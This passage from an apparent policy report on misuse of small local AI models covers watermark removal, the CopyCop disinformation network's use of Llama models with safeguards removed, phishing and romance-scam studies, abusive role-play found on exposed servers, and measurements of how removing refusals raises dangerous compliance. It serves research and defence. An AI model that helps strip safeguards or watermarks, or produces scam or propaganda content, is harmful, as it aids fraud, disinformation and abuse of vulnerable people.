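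If compression accidentally weakens a model's refusals, this matters most for schools, businesses and other users who rely on them. A determined criminal can remove the refusals on purpose, whether or not compression has weakened them.

### Watermarks in text

A watermark can help show that a machine wrote a text, which is the aim of labelling laws in some countries, but it does not stop a model from writing anything. A statistical watermark slightly changes the odds when the software picks each token. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two halves, called green and red, and then makes green tokens a little more likely. The division changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing.

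Anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens. Ordinary text should contain about half. The test score is:

z = (G − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

Here T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. A 300-word email has about 400 tokens, so about 200 should be green by chance. If 260 are green, z is 6, and the chance of that without a watermark is about one in a billion. Short messages are much harder to identify. A 40-token social media post with the same share of green tokens has a z of only 1.9, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

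Because software outside the weights favours the green tokens, someone who runs a local model can use a program that leaves the step out.

A developer can instead train the model to favour green tokens itself, so that the watermark is in the weights as a learned behaviour, much like refusal. Tse and colleagues warn that people can remove or bypass such watermarks by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how it runs. A user might even weaken the watermark unintentionally by fine-tuning on ordinary text. It may therefore identify text from people who use the model as released, but text without it could still come from the model. Casper also lists watermarks that identify copies of the model, rather than its text, among the techniques that need more research.

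### Models small enough for a phone

Of these defences, filtering is best suited to a model that other people will compress, because rounding or removing weights cannot add facts the model never learned. But the protection is probably weaker in small models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had less effect at smaller sizes, as did Maiwald and colleagues, and small models are also cheaper to retrain. At 3 billion parameters, a typical size for a phone, restoring the protein models' lost abilities cost less than $80.

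Since small models recall few facts anyway, a user with a difficult technical aim would probably give the model documents to work from, which filtering does not prevent. A small model's refusals may also be less reliable after compression. The largest losses Kadadekar reported, of 55 to 68 points, were all in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

Developers can still filter the training data for small models as well as large ones, choose a safe teacher for distillation, and publish compressed copies they have tested. These measures protect ordinary users and make specialist knowledge somewhat harder to obtain. They do little about scam messages or propaganda, because writing these takes no specialist knowledge and users can remove the model's refusals.

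## Disinformation and political persuasion

CopyCop, a network of fake news websites run from Russia, is the best-documented political influence campaign that appears to have run its own language models. Its operators probably used models with 8 billion parameters, which fit on an ordinary laptop once compressed. They generated thousands of articles with these models, but people made most of the stories that spread widely.

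### The CopyCop network

Researchers also call the CopyCop operation Storm-1516. The fullest account of its use of local models is *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) by the American security company Recorded Future, which counted more than 300 websites that the network had set up that year. They included 94 aimed at Germany's federal election, at least 141 posing as French news outlets and 35 posing as American ones. The network also invented a fact-checking organisation, Truefact, which published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before.

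Most of the material on the sites is real news that a language model has rewritten, often with a slant against Ukraine and Western governments. These articles make an invented newspaper look like a working one. The rest is fabricated stories about particular people, backed by forged documents, deepfake videos or interviews with fake whistleblowers. In April 2025, for example, one site carried a video in which a supposed member of a Mexican cartel claimed that Ukraine was selling American weapons to the cartels.

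Many sites publish only rewritten news until the operators need them for a fabricated story. Sympathetic influencers then spread the story on social media. Of the 35 American sites that Recorded Future examined, only six had published an original fabrication or been mentioned on social media.

### Who runs it and who pays

Recorded Future judges it very likely that John Mark Dougan operates the sites, with support from a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Dougan is a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT—it's run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025) reports that he has consistently denied ties to the Russian government and that the European Union sanctioned him in December 2025.

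The claim about GRU money began with documents that a European intelligence service obtained and the Washington Post reviewed in October 2024. According to the Post's article, which the Sun Journal carried, the documents show that a GRU officer funded Dougan. Recorded Future cites the Post and the US Treasury for the more specific claim that the GRU helped pay for the servers that ran his language models. A French government report published by the SGDSN, the prime minister's security secretariat, describes the operation only as "potentially" coordinated by a Russian intelligence service.

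In November 2026 hackers published messages and files from Dougan's computers. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* that the data confirm the think tank's funding. In 2022 and 2023 an associate, Yuri Khoroshevsky, regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites. Earlier media reports had identified Khoroshevsky as a member of GRU Unit 29155, which handles sabotage and political influence.

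These receipts strengthen the link to the GRU but don't show who paid for the language models. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, after the payments that Hock describes. The source of the leak is anonymous and says the data are incomplete. According to Bernhard (2026, *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"*), the German newsroom CORRECTIV checked samples against other data where it could, and one person confirmed having sent an email that appears in the leak. The files also include a simulation of a program that Dougan developed to spread AI-written articles in bulk.

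According to *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), Dougan received virtually no money for this work and was increasingly at odds with his Russian contacts by 2026.

### The evidence for self-hosted models

The network did not start with local models. In *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), Recorded Future found signs that it was very likely using OpenAI's. The case that it later ran its own rests on several pieces of evidence:

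- **Dougan's own words.** At a round table in Moscow in January 2025 he complained that Western models were biased, mentioned a version of Llama with its safeguards removed, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on.
- **A script on television.** In an interview with French media, Dougan showed a program that called Ollama, which runs local models.
- **A login page.** In March 2025 a website tied to Dougan displayed the login page of Open WebUI, a program that people often use to chat with self-hosted models.
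- **Stray model text.** An article from February 2025 included a message in which the model said that its knowledge ended in January 2023.

Recorded Future used that date to narrow down the model, and the closest match it found was an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a knowledge cut-off of March 2023. It then picked out the two most popular versions of that model with safeguards removed. This is a weak way to identify a model, because the cut-off dates in models' outputs are often wrong and popularity doesn't show which version a particular person downloaded. Recorded Future also calls the base model both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but the size is the same either way.

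The claims about CopyCop therefore deserve different levels of confidence.

| Claim | Recorded Future's judgement | What else bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses language models to rewrite news | Almost certain | Leaked instructions on dozens of its French sites |
| It hosts its own models, with safeguards removed | Very likely | Dougan's statements, the script and the login page |
| It used one of two particular 8-billion-parameter models | "Likely" in one passage, "potentially" in another | A later test fits Llama 3 but also fits other models |
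| The GRU helped pay for the model servers | Reported, citing the Washington Post and US Treasury | The leaked receipts concern websites and predate Llama 3 |
| Local models made the network more error-prone | Likely | It made similar errors with OpenAI's models |

Even if every claim is right, the network may not have run the models on consumer hardware. Recorded Future describes self-hosted servers. The models it suspects the network used are small enough to run on a laptop, but a network that publishes around the clock has good reason to use a server.

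### What the French articles reveal

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, examined 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites. They used a language model to search for text that the operators had not meant to publish, and found it on 50 of the sites. In 115 articles, the model that generated the text had left comments about its task. Another 81 contained a role it had adopted, such as an expert with 30 years of experience, and 42 contained stray English. These counts are approximate because nobody checked the search against a human-labelled sample.

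One CopyCop article included a checklist of ten instructions, with the model's notes on how it had followed each one. The instructions included rewriting the source article in French, leaving out the names of other media, condemning President Macron and President Zelensky, and talking positively about Vladimir Putin. Statistics from the whole collection were consistent with several of these instructions. Quotations made up about 11% of sentences in the average CopyCop article, compared with 32% in articles from the ordinary French press, and the CopyCop articles were more negative.

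The researchers also tested which family of models had written the articles. Language models tend to make fewer changes when they rewrite text that a model produced. The researchers asked seven models to rewrite every article in seven ways and scored how much survived:

similarity = 1 − (number of character changes ÷ length of the longer text)

If a model makes 300 changes to a 1,000-character article and the length stays the same, the score is 0.7. As expected, the three Llama models that Recorded Future had suspected all changed the CopyCop articles less than the ordinary press articles. Two models from the Mistral family, which nobody had suspected, did the same, and a Mistral model showed the largest difference. A Qwen model showed no significant difference, and a Gemma model showed the reverse. The test supports the Llama theory but doesn't rule out Mistral, and it cannot show where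 the model ran.

### Whether weak models held the network back

Recorded Future argues that local models probably hampered CopyCop. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's operators seem to have struggled to get output in JSON, a structured format that lets a program put the headline and the text in the right places. Software that doesn't check the output also publishes any remarks the model adds. For example, an American site's "exclusive" about Russian plans to attack Ukraine ended with a note that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise.

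However, the network made the same kind of mistake in 2024, when it very likely used OpenAI's models. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site contained the operators' instruction to rewrite the text against Macron's "liberal policies". The network published articles automatically without anyone reading them, which explains both sets of errors. A weaker model may have made the errors more frequent, but nobody has published error rates that would show this.

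This constraint is unlikely to last. Software can force a model to produce valid JSON, and Icard and colleagues used such software for their own search. Small models also follow instructions much better than they did in 2024.

CopyCop's earlier use of OpenAI's models also suggests that it did not need a model without refusals for most of its work. A request to rewrite a news story from a conservative point of view looks like ordinary editing. Running its own models mainly protected the network from being noticed and banned, and let Dougan plan to fine-tune them on Russian state media.

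### How long a laptop would take

Recorded Future's 2024 report gave 19,000 as the total number of articles CopyCop had uploaded as of March 2024. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* misreads that report and puts CopyCop's 2024 output at over 19,000 articles a month. Recorded Future also found twelve websites that mostly appeared to upload automatically every hour. If each upload was one article, they would have published about 8,600 articles in a 30-day month.

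The total is still useful for working out how much computing such a campaign needs. Suppose each article is 800 tokens long, or about 600 words:

19,000 articles × 800 tokens = 15.2 million tokens

15.2 million tokens ÷ 27 tokens per second ≈ 563,000 seconds, or about 6.5 days

The speed is the maximum calculated earlier for a laptop running a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters. The French articles that Icard and colleagues collected averaged only about 250 tokens. At that length, the laptop would finish in about two days. If it drew 60 watts, the longer job would use about 9 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few dollars in most countries.

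A person who spent half an hour rewriting each article would need 9,500 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. A government can easily afford five writers for a year. The saving matters more to a small group or a single activist, although a hosted model would also give them most of it.

The calculation covers only the writing. It leaves out the time to read each source article, failed attempts, the slowdown as the model's cache grows, and any human review. It also leaves out most of what made CopyCop an influence campaign: hundreds of web addresses and throwaway email accounts, the fake videos and documents, and the influencers who spread them.

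### Other operations that used local models

Few other cases are as well documented. The clearest example in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 threat reports is still the unconfirmed account of Chinese teams experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

A website whose text did not come from a hosted model may have copied it rather than generated it with a local model. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, very likely from Russia, that wrote social media comments promoting a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website. Many were copies of real academic papers, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Copying costs even less than running a model, so estimates of marginal risk should include it in the baseline.

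### Whether small models persuade as well as large ones

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasiveness changes with model size in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, published in PNAS. They used 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters up to leading hosted models of the time, to write 720 messages on ten US political issues. They then measured whether the messages changed participants' opinions in a randomised survey experiment with 25,982 people.

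In one study, larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly with size. The leading models did only slightly better than models a tenth as large or smaller. Most of the difference came from whether a model could write coherently and stay on topic, and size had no statistically significant effect after adjusting for this. A model that can write a clear political message is therefore likely to have most of the persuasive power of the leading models, and many models that fit on a laptop can write one.

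In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims that the models made. The conversations moved opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than a short written message did.

Larger models were more persuasive in conversation too, but training and instructions could matter more. Extra training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. The most effective instructions told the model to fill its replies with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point on average.

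One training method that is especially relevant to local models used a separate model, trained on earlier conversations, to predict which reply would persuade most. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the best prediction. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much stronger hosted model without such training. A small model would not necessarily match a large one that had the same help.

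A propagandist's laptop would also have to write several replies for each one sent, which multiplies its work. Collecting thousands of conversations to learn from is expensive too. The more persuasive models also made more false claims, which would deter a careful campaign but probably not one like CopyCop.

Most participants in both studies read the message or continued the conversation because it was part of a study they had agreed to join. Outside an experiment, people scroll past political messages and can close a chat with a stranger at any time. The experiments measure how much a message persuades people who pay attention, but not how many people a campaign can get to pay attention.

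### The case that cheap text changes little

Many researchers think the main limit on disinformation is the difficulty of reaching an audience. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that false and misleading content was already plentiful before language models, and that most people saw little of it because they got their news from mainstream sources. People who seek it out can already find more than they can read. On this view, producing more of it or improving the writing has little effect.

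In May 2024, the Russia-linked network CopyCop registered 120 new websites within three days to target the US elections. In *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), Recorded Future found that by early June the sites' AI-written articles had received little or no amplification on social media. Fabrications written by people spread much further. One post sharing a false story that Zelensky had bought a former home of King Charles drew over 250,000 views in 24 hours. The network's 19,000 rewritten articles would have needed more than 13 views each on average to match that post.

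Recorded Future believes that Portal Kombat, another Russian network, probably publishes more than CopyCop, but that CopyCop's stories regularly spread to several social media platforms. The difference in the two networks' reach is therefore not explained by how much they publish.

Russian operations also put a lot of effort into impersonating trusted news outlets. According to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), the monitoring company NewsGuard counted 906 fake reports in the names of real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026. Euronews was impersonated most often, with 82 reports. The headline of NewsGuard's own *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports an 850% rise over the past year. A text model does not supply the logos and cloned reporters' voices that can make these false stories believable.

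infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026) reports on a study that estimated how much website text came from AI between mid-2022 and mid-2025. The study found no statistically significant evidence that the growth of AI text had made online text less accurate. An average over the whole web could still miss a campaign aimed at one election or one language.

### The case that it matters

Rewritten news may help the fabricated stories even if hardly anyone reads it, because a reader who clicks on a shocking claim has less reason to be suspicious if the website also carries hundreds of ordinary articles. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier Dougan site, DCWeekly, in *Generative propaganda*. After the site adopted AI tools, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, which remained as persuasive as before in a survey experiment. These results do not show that the site gained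 readers.

Translation probably helps disinformation networks more than extra volume in English. Recorded Future sees Truefact's Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili pages as an example of how models help a network reach new audiences. There may be fewer false stories in these languages, and fewer fact-checkers to answer them. Suitable models are also becoming easier to get. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open-weight model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. A small model will still write much better in some languages than in others, and a clumsy article may put off native readers.

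Personalising messages added very little to their persuasiveness in the Science experiment, although researchers have long worried that models would let propagandists write a different message for every voter. Personalisation might do more for a propagandist with detailed private information about a person, but such information is often harder to obtain than the text.

Coordinated automated accounts are a more serious worry. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues warn that many AI-run accounts could hold conversations, adapt to replies and make an opinion falsely appear widely shared. Easily generated text could then help an operator gain trust, because people often judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it. If the accounts ran on a local model, investigators would also have no provider records to help link them. But the operator would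 still need accounts that look genuine, and social networks can detect coordinated accounts by their connections and timing, whatever model writes the posts.

Some campaigns now write articles to influence AI systems. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, describes an Israel-funded institute that mass-produces AI-written essays so that chatbots will pick them up and to influence search results. Dougan has also spoken openly of wanting to influence language models. An article in this kind of campaign can have an effect even if no person reads it, so volume may matter.

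There is some evidence that propaganda published online can influence chatbots. Euromaidan Press recounts that in March 2025 NewsGuard found four leading chatbots repeating a false claim, taken from a staged Storm-1516 video, that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding state-adjacent propaganda in public web collections that developers use to train models. When DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of some known articles, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But a model can memorise an article without repeating its claims in answer to ordinary questions, and developers can filter out known propaganda sites.

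Language models can also help an influence operation win the trust of editors. The Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used ChatGPT and fake journalists to place propaganda in real news outlets. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity and that they were the first operations it had considered high-impact. A good local model could probably write much of the same correspondence.

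### The 2026 elections

The websites that Icard and colleagues studied have all shut down, but the wider operation has continued. Hock reports that Storm-1516 tried to stir up voters before two German state elections in 2026. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) describes false claims against three Democratic candidates for the US Senate in the weeks before the November midterms.

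These were fabrications about named people, as in the network's earlier attacks on Kamala Harris and Germany's Greens. A local model could have written the accompanying articles, but writing them would have been one of the easiest parts of the work. The network still needed a convincing story and people with large followings to repeat it, and YAC News notes that Trump's allies had repeated some of its earlier claims.

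The midterms are only a partial test of what local models can do. Researchers can find fake websites and viral videos whichever model the operators used, so they would probably notice a large campaign that relied on them. They are much less likely to detect a few hundred careful social media accounts or private conversations with voters, which is where a persuasive local model would be most useful.

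## Scams and sexual or abusive content

Unlike propaganda, a scam can succeed by getting just one person to click a link or send money, and abusive text generated for private use doesn't have to reach anyone else. A modest local model may therefore be enough for either. Researchers have tested phishing emails from small local models on thousands of people, but nearly everything known about language models in romance scams comes from studies of hosted models. The best evidence on abusive text comes from a few self-hosted servers that exposed the prompts people sent to them.

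### Phishing emails from hosted models

Early models wrote less effective phishing emails than skilled people did. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% of recipients clicked links in GPT-4's emails, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules.

A year later the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing. An ordinary phishing email got 12% of its recipients to click. Experts' emails and fully automated ones both reached 54%, and automated emails that a person had checked reached 56%. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports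 the same rates.

With only about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a 20-point difference between experts and AI. The automated system wrote a separate email for each person, while the experts wrote one for their whole group. The researchers used two hosted models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried the open-weight Llama 3.1 but sent none of its emails.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. The researchers also asked six leading models for scam messages, including one supposedly from a grandchild in distress who needs money. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied with at least one type of request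 at least 70% of the time, so a scammer in 2025 did not need a local model to avoid refusals.

### A large test of local models

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested models that fit on consumer hardware in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They worked with a German university that runs phishing training for its 7,741 employees. Local models with 3 to 14 billion parameters summarised public web pages about 3,310 of the employees and wrote each of those employees an email. A researcher with phishing expertise wrote to another 100, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o.

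| Type of email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by local models | Employees with public information online | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | Employees with public information online | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic | Employees with public information online | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Generic | Employees without it | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |

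The study reports a 10.0% click rate for the local models' emails, counting those that never arrived. It concludes that personalisation nearly tripled the rate, but most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information online, who clicked less often. Among employees with such information, personalisation raised the rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, which is less than double but too large a difference to be explained by chance. The researcher's emails had a far higher click rate than the models', although with 99 emails the researcher's true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

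Czybik and colleagues ran the models on one data-centre card. A 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 8 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, so it would also fit on many laptops and gaming cards. Processing 4,010 people took about 50 hours and cost roughly $120, or $0.03 per person. The card reads memory about six times as fast as a laptop with a memory bandwidth of 120 GB per second, so the same job would take around 12 days on the laptop.

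The attack still depended slightly on a hosted model. Small models often wrote badly structured emails, so the researchers used synthetic examples from GPT-4o to fine-tune the model that wrote the final messages.

The click rate is also hard to apply elsewhere for other reasons. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the rate. It also let the emails bypass its spam filter, though in a separate check the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. The study measured only clicks, not stolen passwords or money.

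Employees with the most public information clicked 6.3% of the time, about half as often as the others. When given more material, the models tended to write vaguer emails that kept fewer of the details. These employees may also be more careful.

Personal details help a phishing email only if they are accurate. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. The odds that workers said they would open the link rose by 28% with each extra level, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The workers only reported what they would do, and they knew the emails were simulated phishing. Still, the result suggests a small model loses some of its advantage when it confuses two people with similar names, as sometimes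 happened at the German university.

The local models in that experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and models of the same size have improved a lot since. Their refusals may not be much of an obstacle. *GuardPhish* (2026) tested eight open-weight models offline and measured how often they produced usable phishing emails, without sending any to real people. The rate was 4% for one model with 8 billion parameters and 89% for another with 14 billion.

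The use of small models in other kinds of fraud is mostly inferred. Puri estimated the computing needed to repeat historical cases of phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake sexual images, and found that consumer-grade hardware could handle nearly all of them. The estimate assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters work well enough for these purposes. The German experiment supports that assumption for phishing. For voice cloning, Puri cites a study in which people recognised fake audio from lightweight models only about 60% of the time. Puri notes that reports of real attacks rarely disclose which model the criminals used.

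### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends someone online and, after weeks of conversation, persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of these scams from guarded compounds, often with trafficked workers.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in romance scam operations. In one division of about 300 people, 87% made first contact with victims or built their trust, mostly by text and from scripts. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

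The researchers also began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Some groups were also testing automatic greetings, or having one worker run several AI-assisted conversations at once. Nobody described a scam that a model ran from start to finish, and senior staff still handled the final stage.

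None of this is evidence of local use. Because managers feared government surveillance, they told workers to avoid Chinese models. Running a Chinese model locally would have avoided that problem, so these groups may not have considered it, or may have preferred ChatGPT for its quality.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust by itself. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one of them was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI system persuaded 46% of the volunteers it asked, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers reported more trust in the AI system than in the human partners.

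The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and the two partners recommended different apps. The researchers had also asked volunteers to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. The trial shows that a good hosted model can keep up a friendly deception for a week, but it gives little evidence of how many people would lose money.

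A small model might manage much of the same conversation. The AI system in the trial sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, and people accepted a simple apology, so a weaker model's mistakes might not reveal that it is an AI. Interviewees said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a hosted model, but local models could change the costs. A laptop that generates 27 tokens per second could write about 2,400 thirty-word replies an hour, not counting the time needed to read each conversation. No published trial has tested a small local model in this role.

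Even on hosted models, screening each message does little to stop romance scams. Three widely used content filters correctly detected none of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations because the messages looked like ordinary kindness, though one of the filters flagged nearly 98% of fake tax demands. A romance scammer who moved to a local model would mainly escape the provider's ability to link many conversations to one account.

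### Prompts leaking from self-hosted servers

In March 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) searched for computers running llama.cpp that were open to the internet. It found about 400 at any one time, far fewer than the exposed Ollama machines that SentinelLABS later counted. Of these, 117 let any visitor read the most recent prompts. Most of the 117 showed no sign of regular use, as 50 displayed a standard test question and 44 had no prompt.

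Three servers were running long sexual role-plays. UpGuard checked the two busiest once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages in 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved fictional children.

This is direct evidence that people use self-hosted models for sexual role-play involving children, but it comes from two servers on one day. It can't show how common such use is, or whether the messages came from one person or hundreds. The scenario count is also approximate because the method compared only the first 100 characters of each message.

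The three servers ran models with about 70 billion parameters. At 4.5 bits per weight, such a model needs about 39 GB of memory, too much for a single gaming card. A laptop with 64 GB of memory could hold it but would generate only about three tokens per second. Role-play needs little complicated reasoning, so smaller models could probably do it too.

UpGuard notes that many websites already offer "uncensored" role-play with characters their users create, so local models add less risk than they would if all hosted services refused such requests. Unlike a local model, however, a website can close or give its records to the police.

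### What happened with image models

Image models became small enough to run on home computers before capable language models did, and their misuse shows what can follow when people can freely download and adapt a model. Puri describes a 2019 app that used a lightweight model to make fake nude images, and copies of it still circulate.

Small add-on files called LoRAs can make an image model depict a particular person. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one Hugging Face user was offering more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nude images of political figures, including members of Congress. Hugging Face prohibits this content and had removed some similar files after earlier investigations, but Transformer found many others still available. The report shows that the tools are easy to get but doesn't show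 how many people used them.

Hugging Face also hosts image tools that run in a web browser. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) reports that, in a test by the nonprofit AI Forensics, seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools there accepted a request to undress a woman in a picture. Hugging Face can switch off these hosted tools, unlike the downloadable add-on files.

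The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the charity found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These newer figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

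Comparing 2026 with 2025 makes the rise in still images look steeper than the longer trend. According to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the 2025 total was 14% higher than in 2024. That puts 2024 at about 7,000, nearly all still images, so still images fell in 2025 while videos increased enormously. The 2026 pace is still well above that of 2024. The counts depend on what analysts find, and they don't show which model made an image or where it ran.

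Children are also reporting more fake sexual images of themselves. A British service that helps them get sexual images taken down received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of the images may have been made with ordinary image editing instead of AI.

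Abusive text may not follow the same path as abusive images. Image models probably added more new capability than language models, because few people could fake a convincing photograph before image models existed, but anyone can write an abusive story. A fake image of a real child also harms that child when it spreads, while a role-play about a fictional character has no such direct victim. Analysts can find and count images that people share, but a private text conversation may leave no copy outside the user's computer. Nobody publishes a count of abusive text comparable to the IWF's, so its scale is unknown.

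### Where others can still step in

A fraudster who writes messages in private still has to deliver them and collect the money. One of the people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment, which it could do without knowing who or what had written the message.

BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute involved in the German phishing experiment, recommends that organisations train staff with personalised examples and assume in their planning that attackers will get into some accounts. It adds that a second login check can make a stolen password much less useful. Personalised emails can still share traits, and a filter could have blocked those in the experiment by their repeated sender names.

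These defences miss many scams. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that accounts linked to scams laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years, and that authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators. But each payment creates a record that investigators can follow.

Payment companies can also pressure websites that distribute abusive tools, though users may move the files elsewhere. The model-sharing site Civitai banned models that depict real people after payment processors pressured it. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

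Someone can generate abusive text on a laptop without sending it to a victim, selling it or uploading it. A hosting platform might still refuse to supply the model, and police might find the text if they examine the laptop for another reason.

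## Cyberattacks and biological hazards

Fluent text is enough for a scam, but breaking into a well-defended computer or making a biological virus takes expert skill. Models that fit on a laptop have less of that skill than the largest models, so size still limits these harms. The limit looks more temporary for hacking than for biology, where much of the difficulty lies in physical work.

### How the safety gap grows with size

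In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the "safety gap", which is how much more dangerous a model becomes once someone removes its refusals. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

A direct test would need realistic questions about weapons with expert answers. The researchers knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be a hazard. They used a substitute:

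effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking that a model answers correctly. The questions relate to weapons or attacks but are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of 1,111 openly dangerous requests that a model answers. With its safeguards removed, Llama 3.1 8B got 74% of the biology questions right and complied with 98% of the dangerous biology requests, for a score of 0.74 × 0.98, or about 0.73. The original model was just as accurate but complied with almost none of the requests, so it scored about zero.

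The table gives each model's score before and after removal, worked out from the study's figures.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 → 0.38 | 0.01 → 0.24 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.35 | 0.01 → 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.53 | 0.00 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 → 0.81 | 0.14 → 0.64 | 0.07 → 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.04 → 0.64 | 0.03 → 0.54 |
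| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.38 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.18 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.29 → 0.38 | 0.24 → 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 → 0.73 | 0.20 → 0.49 | 0.11 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.16 → 0.81 | 0.11 → 0.61 | 0.13 → 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.18 → 0.82 | 0.13 → 0.61 | 0.13 → 0.63 |

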